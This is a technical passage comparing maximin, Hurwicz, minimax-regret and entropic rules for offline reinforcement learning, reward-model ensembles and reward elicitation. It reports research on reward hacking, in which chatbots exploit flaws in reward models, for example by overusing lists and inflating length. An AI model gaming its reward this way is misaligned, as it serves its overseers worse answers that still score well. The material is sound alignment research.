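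The guarantees also require the set to contain the truth, and more data of the same kind cannot ensure that. Jin and colleagues assume that the log comes from the same decision process in which the policy will act. If the warehouse robot's log contains 10,000 trips past the stairs, all on dry floors, the confidence interval for the short route is very narrow. The robot then chooses that route based on its lower confidence bound, even when the floor is wet and the expected return is −23.

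Rare disasters can be missing from the log even when conditions stay the same. After 300 trips without an accident, an accident rate of 1% is still just compatible with the log at 95% confidence. If an accident means losing 1,000 points, the worst case should include an expected loss of 10 points per trip. An interval computed from the spread of the observed rewards leaves this out, because none of those rewards came from an accident. Designers have to add the possible loss to the uncertainty set using knowledge from outside the log.

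## Combining an ensemble's estimates: minimum, average or weighted mix

Reliable confidence intervals are hard to compute for large neural networks, so many methods measure uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same task. Each model starts from different random weights and often sees the data in a different order. The models usually agree on familiar inputs and disagree more on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a rough sign of missing data.

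Some ensembles estimate the value of an agent's actions, and others consist of reward models, which learn from human judgments to score a chatbot's answers. In both cases the learning algorithm needs one number for each action or answer, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the estimates. If each model is treated as one possible world, this is a choice under ignorance.

Relying on a single reward model is risky because of the optimizer's curse. A chatbot trained to get high scores will find answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse.

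### Five models, four choices

Suppose five reward models score four possible answers to the same question. Models 1 to 4 agree on every answer, and model 5 differs.

| Answer | Models 1–4 (each) | Model 5 | Mean | Minimum | ¾ minimum + ¼ maximum | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | **5.6** | 0 | 1.75 | 1.68 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 3 | **4.5** | 1.32 |
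| D | 5 | 3 | 4.6 | 3 | 3.5 | **4.28** |

The mean is the Laplace rule, the minimum is the maximin rule, and the mix is the Hurwicz rule with β = 0.25. Minimax regret also chooses C, whose largest shortfall is 4. The last column subtracts half the variance, which is the average squared distance of the five scores from their mean. This penalty is popular but is not one of the four standard rules.

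Unlike any of them, it can also violate strong domination. C's penalized score is 1.32, although no model scores C below 3. An answer that all five models scored 2 would therefore rank above C, even though every model scores C higher.

The penalty also makes the combined score nonlinear. If every score were ten times as large, the variance would be a hundred times as large, D's score would fall to 14, and B would win with 40. A penalty weight tuned for one set of reward models may therefore not suit a set with a different scale. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance fixes the scale problem, but C would still get only 1.8.

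### BCQ's mix of two estimates

The clearest use of the Hurwicz rule is in BCQ, short for batch-constrained deep Q-learning, an offline method that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. To estimate the value of a logged action, BCQ needs the value of the next state *s′*, which it computes in four steps:

1. A generative model trained on the log proposes ten actions that resemble the logged ones.
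2. A second network adjusts each action slightly, within a fixed range.
3. Two value networks, Q₁ and Q₂, estimate the value of each adjusted action.
4. Both networks then learn to predict the target

r + γ × max over *a* of [0.75 × min(Q₁, Q₂) + 0.25 × max(Q₁, Q₂)].

For example, suppose the two networks value one action at 10 and 16 and another at 11 and 11.4. The mixed scores are 11.5 and 11.1, so the first action sets the target. With an immediate reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is about 12.4. An earlier method, Clipped Double Q-learning, uses only the minimum, so it would select the second action and give a target of about 11.9.

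With only two estimates, the mix equals their average minus a quarter of the difference between them, which is half a standard deviation. The usual objections to the Hurwicz rule then mostly don't apply, because there are no middle estimates to ignore and the minimum's larger weight makes the rule satisfy the hedging axiom. With three or more networks, the rule would again ignore the middle estimates and violate the axiom.

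Fujimoto and colleagues did not report how the results change with the weight of 0.75. Their ablation varied the range of the adjustments in step 2, and performance fell as the range grew. In their simulated robot tasks, only BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data every time, but this does not show how much the Hurwicz mix contributed. When BCQ acts, it ranks actions by the first network alone, so the mix affects the choice of action only through what the networks learn.

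A second experiment raises doubts about ensembles in general. Fujimoto and colleagues trained ensembles of 4 and 10 value networks on a million expert transitions from a hopping robot, then trained a policy to take the actions on which the networks disagreed least. If disagreement were a good measure of unfamiliarity, the policy would have imitated the expert. The policy did not stay close to the expert's actions with either ensemble, although the value estimates remained stable.

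### How much weight should the best case get?

Denœux reports a proposal to choose the weight on the worst case by treating it as the chooser's subjective probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. BCQ's weight would then express a 75% probability, so its designers would no longer be choosing under ignorance. Another proposal sets the weight automatically, putting more weight on the worst case when the evidence is less specific, but Denœux considers it weakly justified.

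Designers can also pair a pessimistic method with optimistic exploration. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate exploration policy to a worst-case method that tries to keep costs below a safety limit. The exploration policy uses a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. If that cost estimate is within the limit, the policy moves towards higher reward. Otherwise, it moves towards lower cost.

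Optimism makes sense in a simulator, where the agent can try an overrated action and correct its estimate from the result. On a real machine, it means trying actions whose true cost may exceed the limit. It has no such benefit with a fixed log, because no new data arrive to correct the error.

The Hurwicz rule also works with ranges that do not come from ensembles. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) applies it to each option's interval of expected utilities when the probabilities are only partly known. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2023) does something similar for treatment policies when the data give only upper and lower bounds on how much a treatment helps each kind of person.

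Suppose a job-training programme changes the earnings of some group by between −2 and +5. A planner who applies maximin to this effect withholds the training, because it might lower earnings. A planner using the Hurwicz rule provides it if the weight on the best case is above 2/7, or about 0.29. A planner using minimax regret also provides it, because withholding it could forgo a gain of 5, while providing it could lower earnings by at most 2.

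D'Adamo shows that minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule with β = 0.5 give the same policy if the policy can treat each group separately, but can give different policies otherwise. Suppose a programme must admit both of two groups or neither, and the effects are between 1 and 5 for one group and between −7 and 1.5 for the other. The midpoints, 3 and −2.75, have a positive sum, so the Hurwicz rule admits both groups. Compared with the best separate decision for each group, admitting both could be worse by up to 7 and admitting neither by up to 6.5, so minimax regret admits neither. When D'Adamo applied the rules to data from a US job-training study, the maximin policy treated nobody.

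### The reward-ensemble experiments of 2023

Chatbot developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, then train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. They usually add a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the chatbot's answers and those it gave before this training. A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

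Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. In place of human judges, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs of answers used to train ensembles of five smaller models, each with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to approximate how often human judges disagree.

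In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

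Disagreement among the models helps explain why the mean did worse. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently led the chatbot towards answers that only some of the models overrated.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable result with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* For each task and model size, they took five language models that had been pretrained separately (initially trained on general text) and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

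On a summarization task, the largest single reward models led to summaries that beat those of the original chatbot 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the estimates of five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with small models on this task.

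The two studies used different judges. Coste and colleagues used the gold model, so any flaw it shared with the small models counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models missed some reward hacking that an independent language model detected. The cautious rules' success in the experiments by Coste and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence about human preferences.

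*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a design that needs less compute, in which one reward model has three output layers. It performed about as well as three separate models, but this result has the same limitation, since a larger reward model again scored the results. These models were small by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern that having members that differ from one another helped more than choosing a cautious rule.

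### One formula for the mean and the minimum

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the mean and the minimum are two limits of one formula. The derivation for *k* models with scores r₁ to r_k is as follows.

1. Start with equal weights of 1/*k*. An imaginary opponent can choose other weights q₁ to q_k, but pays α for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The opponent minimizes the sum of qᵢrᵢ + α × qᵢ log(*k*qᵢ) over all models.
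2. Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights adding up to 1, makes each qᵢ proportional to exp(−rᵢ/α). Lower scores therefore get more weight.
3. Let Z be the average of exp(−rᵢ/α) over the models. Then log(*k*qᵢ) = −rᵢ/α − log Z. Putting this into the opponent's total cancels the rᵢ terms and leaves the score

−α log Z.

This is the *entropic* score. It has the same form as the worst-case formula for uncertainty-penalized offline methods, but it averages over reward models instead of next states. A very large α penalizes changes to the weights so heavily that the score approaches the mean. As α approaches 0, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, so the result approaches the minimum.

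In the five-model table, the entropic score selects B when α is below about 0.72, D when α is between about 0.72 and 4.65, and A when α is higher. It never selects C, which the Hurwicz rule chose because of its single high score.

Economists call preferences of this kind *multiplier preferences*, after work by Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. Their 2008 book *Robustness* is one of the sources for the opponent in step 1. A person with multiplier preferences has a reference model but does not fully trust it. Maxmin expected utility uses a fixed uncertainty set, while multiplier preferences allow every reweighting of the reference model and penalize those further from it more heavily.

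A higher entropic score always means a higher average of −exp(−rᵢ/α), so the entropic rule is also the Laplace rule applied to transformed scores, in which a loss counts for more than an equal gain. It therefore satisfies strict dominance for every positive α, unlike the minimum. Like Laplace, it violates split invariance, but the transformation removes Laplace's shift invariance.

As in the offline case, the variance penalty approximates this formula, with a weight of 1/(2α) on the variance. The approximation is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but it can be poor for lopsided scores such as C's. With α = 1, C's exact score is 3.22, and the approximation gives 1.32.

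The exact score is a weighted average of the members' scores plus a penalty that is never negative, so it cannot fall below the lowest of those scores. The approximation can fall below the lowest score because the variance grows with the square of the members' disagreement, while the gap between the mean and the minimum grows only in proportion to the disagreement. Hahami and colleagues plot an example in which two of ten models score an answer much lower than the other eight. The approximation falls below the two low scores once α is less than roughly a tenth of the gap between the two groups.

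They still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a single low score strongly affects the result of the exact formula when α is small. But with five models and normally distributed scores, the variance estimate itself has a typical error of about 71%.

Hahami and colleagues' suggested default, which sets α equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in the chatbot's training, also needs testing. With the coefficient of 0.01 from the 2023 experiments, the variance would get a weight of 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.5. Five scores with a standard deviation of only 0.5 would then incur a penalty of 12.5 points. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments and say the default depends on well-calibrated reward models.

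Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, α log of the average of exp(rᵢ/α), from a Bayesian argument in which uncertainty raises the score. With α = 1, it selects C. The mathematics does not require the pessimistic version, which they choose to prevent reward hacking.

### Copied models and arbitrary constants

Split invariance matters for ensembles because designers can easily include near-copies of the same model. Adding one exact copy of model 5 to the table changes three of the five choices.

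| Rule | Original five models | With a copy of model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A (5.6) | C (5) |
| Mean − ½ variance | D (4.28) | B (4) |
| Entropic score, α = 1 | D (4.18) | B (4) |
| Minimum | B (4) | B (4) |
| Hurwicz, β = 0.25 | C (4.5) | C (4.5) |

The copy adds no information, but it changes which answer has the highest mean score, from one that model 5 scores 0 to one that only model 5 scores highly. Real ensembles have milder versions of this problem. If three of five reward models come from the same pretraining run, the scoring tendencies they share get three fifths of the weight in the mean.

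Adding a copy of a model to the ensemble doesn't change the minimum, but adding a distinct model can lower it. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the minimum is on average 1.16 below the truth with five models and 1.54 below it with ten. Designers who add models to measure uncertainty better therefore also make the rule more pessimistic.

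Shift invariance matters more for reward models than for most other uses of maximin. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences in score between answers to the same question. Adding a constant to all its scores for that question leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Suppose model 5's scores in the table all rise by 2. Its preferences stay the same, but the minimum now selects D, because D's minimum rises from 3 to 5 while B's stays at 4. The constant has no meaning, so this switch can't be defended by saying that the bonus changed which world is dangerous. The choices under the mean and minimax regret don't change.

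Eisenstein and colleagues warned that minimums and medians are meaningless if the models use different constants. They added a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This gives the models a common zero point, although that point is a convention and cannot be inferred from people's comparisons.

### Errors that every model shares

No rule for combining scores can correct an error that all the models make. If every model overrates an answer by 6 points, its mean, minimum, Hurwicz, variance-penalized and entropic scores all rise by 6. If the table had a fifth answer, actually worth 2, that all five models scored 8, it would win under each of these rules and under minimax regret. The axioms do not prevent this, because the true reward function is outside the uncertainty set.

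Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. About 8% of the answers in one dataset of helpful conversations were formatted as lists, but after training with an ensemble, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were. In the summarization task, training doubled the length of the summaries. When the reward models scored factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores. The chatbot's answers had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

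*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this explanation. It proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking when the members' errors average out to zero, but not when the members share a mistake. Suppose each model's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and every model also overrates the same answer by 3 points. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the independent errors to about 0.45 but leaves the shared 3-point error unchanged. Taking the minimum lowers the other answers' scores as much as the overrated one's, so it doesn't remove the 3-point advantage either.

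### Pessimism without an ensemble

Some recent methods therefore use a single reward model and look for other signs that a score is unreliable. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune the reward model to give low scores to the answers that best-of-*n* sampling selects. The reward model minimizes

(score of the selected answers − score of a reference policy's answers) + *c* × (error on the human comparisons).

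The second term keeps the reward model from giving every selected answer a bad score. The first term is a difference, so an arbitrary constant in the reward cancels out. As in value-centric pessimism, the method finds a pessimistic reward model before it optimizes the final policy, so the result may not be the maximin policy. On the summarization task, the method raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. The theoretical guarantee again applies only to policies that the data cover.

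Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure unfamiliarity directly in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train a reward model to keep only the features that help predict people's preferences. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers were far in this feature space from the answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. Their method subtracts a penalty based on that distance, and they prove that doing so is equivalent to using a pessimistic objective. The distance can be large even where several reward models would make the same mistake, which disagreement within an ensemble would miss.

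Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply a similar idea to best-of-*n* sampling in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network on a chatbot's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward, as with a lower confidence bound. They train the network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and test it on three sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when choosing from 512 candidates.

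| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Smallest prediction error | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined rule performed best, and it lost only 1.5 points from its peak as the number of candidates grew, compared with 7.7 for the reward model alone. On the two unfamiliar tests, selection worked better without the reward model, which is strong evidence that a reward model can be misleading outside its training data. But the smallest-error rule selects only for typical answers, so it cannot identify an unusual answer that is better.

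## Uncertain reward functions: worst case against regret

Designers can get a few candidate reward functions from a reward-model ensemble, or they can treat every function consistent with what they know about the reward as possible. Suppose they know a robot's dynamics well but know only that its reward function lies in some set ℛ. Each reward function in ℛ is then a world, and the designers can choose a policy that either maximizes the lowest return or minimizes the largest regret across these worlds.

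Rewards are often harder to specify than dynamics, because engineers can measure how a robot moves, but only its users know what they want from it. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, let alone for every state and action. People may also confuse the value of a state itself with the value of the states it leads to.

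### Counting visits

When the dynamics are known, a policy's *visitation frequencies* contain everything needed to compute its return. The frequency f(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.9, the frequencies of any policy add up to 10. The expected return is

r · f = the sum of r(*s*, *a*) × f(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions.

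Dividing f(*s*, *a*) by the total for state *s* gives back the policy's probability of taking *a* there.

The return is linear in the reward function, which makes the worst case much easier to find than for transitions. As Grand-Clément explains, finding the worst reward function for a given policy is a linear minimization, and fast algorithms exist if ℛ is defined by linear inequalities. ℛ need not be rectangular. A stationary maximin policy always exists, but it may have to be randomized, and the best policy can depend on where the agent starts.

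### Regan and Boutilier's algorithm

The pairwise regret of a policy f against a rival g is the most by which g could beat f, that is, the maximum of r · g − r · f over all r in ℛ. The maximum regret of f is its largest pairwise regret against any rival. Regan and Boutilier choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is δ, no policy can beat the chosen policy by more than δ under any reward function in ℛ.

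An imagined adversary picks both the reward function and the rival policy. If ℛ only sets separate lower and upper bounds on each reward, the adversary uses the upper bound wherever the rival goes more often than f, and the lower bound wherever it goes less often. Where both policies go equally often, the rewards cancel out.

Suppose a household robot has 10 discounted visits to divide between mopping and tidying. Its owner values each mopping visit at between 2 and 10 points and each tidying visit at between 4 and 6. The maximin policy only tidies, which guarantees 40 points. But if mopping is worth 10 and tidying 4, that policy falls 60 points short of the best one.

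Dynamic programming does not work here, because it would let the adversary give the same action different rewards at different times. Regan and Boutilier use *constraint generation* instead:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of reward functions and rivals. This is a linear program.
2. Search all of ℛ for the reward function and rival that give this policy the most regret.
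3. If that regret is no higher than the value from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the pair to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose the household robot's first policy only tidies. The adversary chooses rewards of 10 for mopping and 4 for tidying, which gives a regret of 60. The best policy for those rewards only mops. The adversary then chooses 2 for mopping and 6 for tidying, which gives a regret of 40. The best policy against both pairs of rewards gives 60% of its visits to mopping, and its maximum regret is 24. No rewards the adversary can choose give a higher regret, so the algorithm stops.

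The second step takes the most computation because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that minimizing worst-case regret over uncertain rewards is NP-hard. Maximin needs only two linear programs, so it again has a computational advantage that is unrelated to safety. Regan and Boutilier found that dropping the yes-or-no requirement made the search far faster and kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

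### Asking only the questions that matter

Regan and Boutilier compute regret mainly to decide what to ask the user. Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least *b*?", with *b* halfway between the current bounds, so each answer halves the interval between them. Their preferred strategy multiplies the width of each interval by how often the chosen policy or its rival takes that action in that state, and asks about the reward with the largest product.

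In the household example, the robot asks whether mopping is worth at least 6. If the answer is yes, mopping is at least as good as tidying whatever the exact values, so the maximum regret falls from 24 to 0. If the answer is no, it falls to about 13.

On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It left 67.8% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the intervals. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the uncertainty to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. In a larger problem, which assigned computing resources to servers, regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The questions concerned only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68% when they were based on the maximin policy.

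Except at the very start, the regret-guided procedure also gave better worst-case returns than the maximin one. The maximin policy's visits provide no information about the rewards of rival policies, so questions based on them miss much of the relevant information. However, the simulated users always answered correctly, and a wrong answer from a real user could remove the true reward function from the set.

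### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds the set without asking the user anything. It treats the proxy reward, which the designer wrote down, as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

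In their model, a designer whose true reward is *w* writes a proxy with probability proportional to

exp(β × the true return, under *w*, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training).

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *w*. If the training environment contains no lava, reward functions that differ only in how they score lava explain the proxy equally well, so the robot learns nothing from the proxy about how to score lava.

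The experiment used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each cell and had no lava detector. The proxy gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that used Inverse Reward Design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. Both did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. Inference was harder for Inverse Reward Design because the training behaviour it learned from was planned using the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements.

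To plan, the robot draws a sample of reward functions from the inferred distribution and maximizes its return under the worst of them. The probabilities only help select this uncertainty set, and the final choice is maximin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried taking the worst case both once for the whole path and separately at every step. The per-step version, which is the rectangularity assumption again, worked substantially better. With a small sample, it can rely on different reward functions to penalize different kinds of bad terrain, while the whole-path version needs a single function that penalizes them all.

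### Where zero is

Worst-case planning has a problem because its choice can depend on where the zero point of the reward is set. Suppose the designers shift the numbers that describe the terrain so that action 2 scores 0 under every candidate reward function. The robot will then take action 1 only if it beats action 2 under *every* candidate. The shift can change the robot's choice even though each candidate still ranks the actions as before.

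The next table shows the same effect with two policies, P and Q, and two candidate reward functions.

| Version of the second candidate | Returns of P | Returns of Q | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | (5, 1) | (2, 3) | Q | P |
| 4 points added | (5, 5) | (2, 7) | P | P |
| Multiplied by 3 | (5, 3) | (2, 9) | P | Q |

Adding 4 points under the second candidate switches the maximin choice from Q to P, but minimax regret is shift-invariant and still chooses P. (Adding a constant to the reward *per step* is harmless only if every policy runs for the same number of steps. Otherwise it changes how attractive it is to finish early.)

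Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix the zero point by subtracting a reference value from each candidate. They tried three:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it knows little about the reward.
- **Average behaviour in training.** The robot falls back on what it would have done there.
- **All possible paths.** The reference is the logarithm of the sum of exp(return) over every path.

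The last of these is close to the highest available return when one path is much better than the others. Subtracting it makes each score roughly a negative regret, so maximizing the worst score is close to minimax regret. The training reference worked best in their comparison. They think this is because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps for the robot to find a familiar kind of path.

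Minimax regret has another drawback on unfamiliar terrain. Suppose a familiar path earns 5 points and a shortcut across lava earns 7 plus the value of the lava, which could be −10 or 10 because training didn't settle it. Maximin takes the familiar path, because the shortcut might earn −3. It makes the same choice when rewards are measured relative to the familiar path. But the familiar path has a maximum regret of 12 and the shortcut only 8, so minimax regret sends the robot across the lava. If the robot may randomize, it crosses with probability 60%.

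A designer who knows that lava is worth at most 1 point can prevent this, at least for a robot that must commit to one path. The familiar path's largest regret falls to 3, so minimax regret chooses that path. Minimax regret therefore needs a sensible limit on how good unfamiliar things could be, as well as on how bad. Maximin has the opposite fault, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

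### A common scale

Both rules need the candidate reward functions to be on a common scale, and subtracting a reference value does not put them on one. In the last row of the table, multiplying one candidate by 3 changes the choice under both rules.

Regan and Boutilier can put the candidate reward functions on a common scale by asking the user about gambles. The user compares an outcome received for certain with a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability *b* and the worst otherwise. Every candidate then assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best.

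Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a trusted reference policy instead. They scale the proxy and every candidate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the situations that policy visits. The uncertainty set contains every candidate that has a chosen correlation *c* with the proxy there. The worst case for a new policy then has a simple formula:

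1. Any candidate equals *c* × proxy + √(1 − *c*²) × U, where U is a reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. Let *x* be the new policy's average proxy reward. Let D be its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how differently the two distribute their visits.
3. The proxy accounts for *x*² of this difference. An adversary can use the rest to push the average of U down to −√(D − *x*²).
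4. The worst-case return is therefore *c* × *x* − √(1 − *c*²) × √(D − *x*²).

With *c* = 0.4, *x* = 1.5 and D = 6.25, the result is about −1.23, so a policy that looks 1.5 standard deviations better than the reference could actually be 1.23 worse. At the same D, improvement is guaranteed only if the proxy gain exceeds about 2.29. The formula does not limit the loss in situations the reference policy never visits, because the candidate reward functions can take any value there.

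Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control, a tomato-watering game and chatbot training. Its worst-case returns were better than those of an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy without solving for the worst reward. The choice of *c* remains a weak point. For each task, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. But each value defines a different uncertainty set, so these worst cases are not directly comparable, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which one is meaningful.

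### A direct comparison in chatbot training

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies maximin and minimax regret to the same uncertainty sets. Each question's set contains every list of scores whose total absolute difference from the reward model's scores is at most δ.

Suppose the reward model scores three answers 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. Under maximin, the adversary takes 2 points from the most likely answer, so the best policy gives each of the top two answers half the time. Under minimax regret, the adversary adds 2 points to an answer that the policy neglects. The best policy gives the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25%, with a maximum regret of 0.75. Minimax regret makes more use of the reward model's ranking than maximin, which penalizes concentrating on any answer, whatever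 its score.

Wang and colleagues prove that minimax regret does at least as well as maximin whenever that ranking is correct. But with reward hacking, the top-ranked answer is often bad, and then a policy that gives it 75% of the time does more harm than one that gives it half the time. In their algorithm, regret takes the form of a bonus for high-scoring answers that the chatbot rarely gives, whereas pessimistic methods penalize unfamiliar answers.

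They trained a chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters and measured its best improvement with a separate reward model.

| Method | Best improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 |
| Standard training (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Standard training (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

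Both regret versions clearly beat maximin, but the simpler one did slightly worse than standard training with no protection. The full version also smooths the adversary's choice and enlarges the uncertainty set as the chatbot moves away from its starting point, so regret alone does not explain its lead. The results measure average quality as judged by another reward model, so they give little evidence about rare, serious failures.

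### When an unused option changes the choice

Dominitz and Manski describe decision theory as starting from a predetermined set of options, but a software agent's options change whenever someone gives it a new tool. This matters for minimax regret because that rule violates menu independence.

An agent that frees up space on a company's servers can ask an engineer before each deletion or delete old files automatically. Its designers do not know whether the company cares about the files or only about the space. An update then lets the agent wipe whole disks.

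| Policy | Files matter | Only space matters | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 6 | 5 | **4** | 7 |
| Delete automatically | 1 | 9 | 5 | **5** |
| Wipe disks | −20 | 12 | not available | 26 |

Before the update, an agent using minimax regret asks first. Afterwards it deletes automatically, because the 12 points that wiping could earn increase the regret of asking first. Randomizing does not prevent this shift, since the best random mix deletes automatically 44% of the time before the update and 78% afterwards. With or without randomizing, the agent never wipes a disk, so a safety test that only checks whether it misuses the new tool would find nothing wrong. An agent using maximin asks first both before and after the update.

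*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) has a similar example with a delivery robot, which can carry on with goods that may be faulty or check them first. The robot initially chooses to check. It then gains another option, with twice the gains and losses of carrying on. Checking now has a maximum expected regret of 14,999, compared with 10,000 for carrying on, so the robot carries on without checking and does not take the new option.

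Someone could also exploit this deliberately. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that any option that is best in at least one world can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable artificial option. Any rule based on regrets violates menu independence unless it amounts to maximizing an expected payoff under some probabilities.

### Fixing the benchmark in advance

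The designers could instead measure regret against a fixed list of policies. If the server agent's list contains only asking and automatic deletion, the largest regret of asking stays at 4 after the update, and the rule still chooses it. This rule is maximin with the zero point for each reward function set by the listed policies. It satisfies menu independence. It also satisfies shift invariance, as ARMOR's comparison with a reference policy does.

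By Milnor's theorem, only Laplace can satisfy both of these along with ordering, symmetry and strong domination, so the fixed benchmark must violate one of those three, and it violates symmetry. Suppose two policies have returns of (2, 0) and (0, 3). Whichever is the benchmark scores 0 against itself, while the other has a negative worst case, so the benchmark wins. Favoring a tested policy seems reasonable for a system that could do serious damage. The drawback is that the regret figure no longer limits how far the agent falls short of the best available policy. If the company cares only about space, asking first falls short by 7 points, not 4.

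Several methods already use a single fixed benchmark. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) can subtract an expert's return from the agent's under each possible reward function, and measures risk by averaging over the worst few per cent of cases. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), explains that the agent can outperform the expert where the reward is well known and imitate the expert where it is uncertain. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a language model in rounds and compares each new policy with the previous round's, under the reward model that makes the gain smallest. Its benchmark is fixed within a round but changes between rounds, so it protects the original behaviour only indirectly.

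Another answer is to learn the reward function well enough that the set of feasible policies matters less. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, note that a regret bound for one such set generally does not carry over to another. They asked each person about 40 questions comparing overall results of a transplant system, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, and used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gives to each goal. The resulting policy achieved 95% of the value of the best possible allocation in hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy.

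Zilberstein and colleagues show that regret can give the same guarantee if it covers every combination of results, feasible or not. With weights scaled to length 1, the maximum regret is then half the squared distance between the estimated weights and the furthest weights still possible. This approach requires learning about trade-offs that no current policy involves. Regan and Boutilier's method needs fewer questions because it leaves such trade-offs unexplored, but its users may have to answer more questions whenever the agent gains a new ability.
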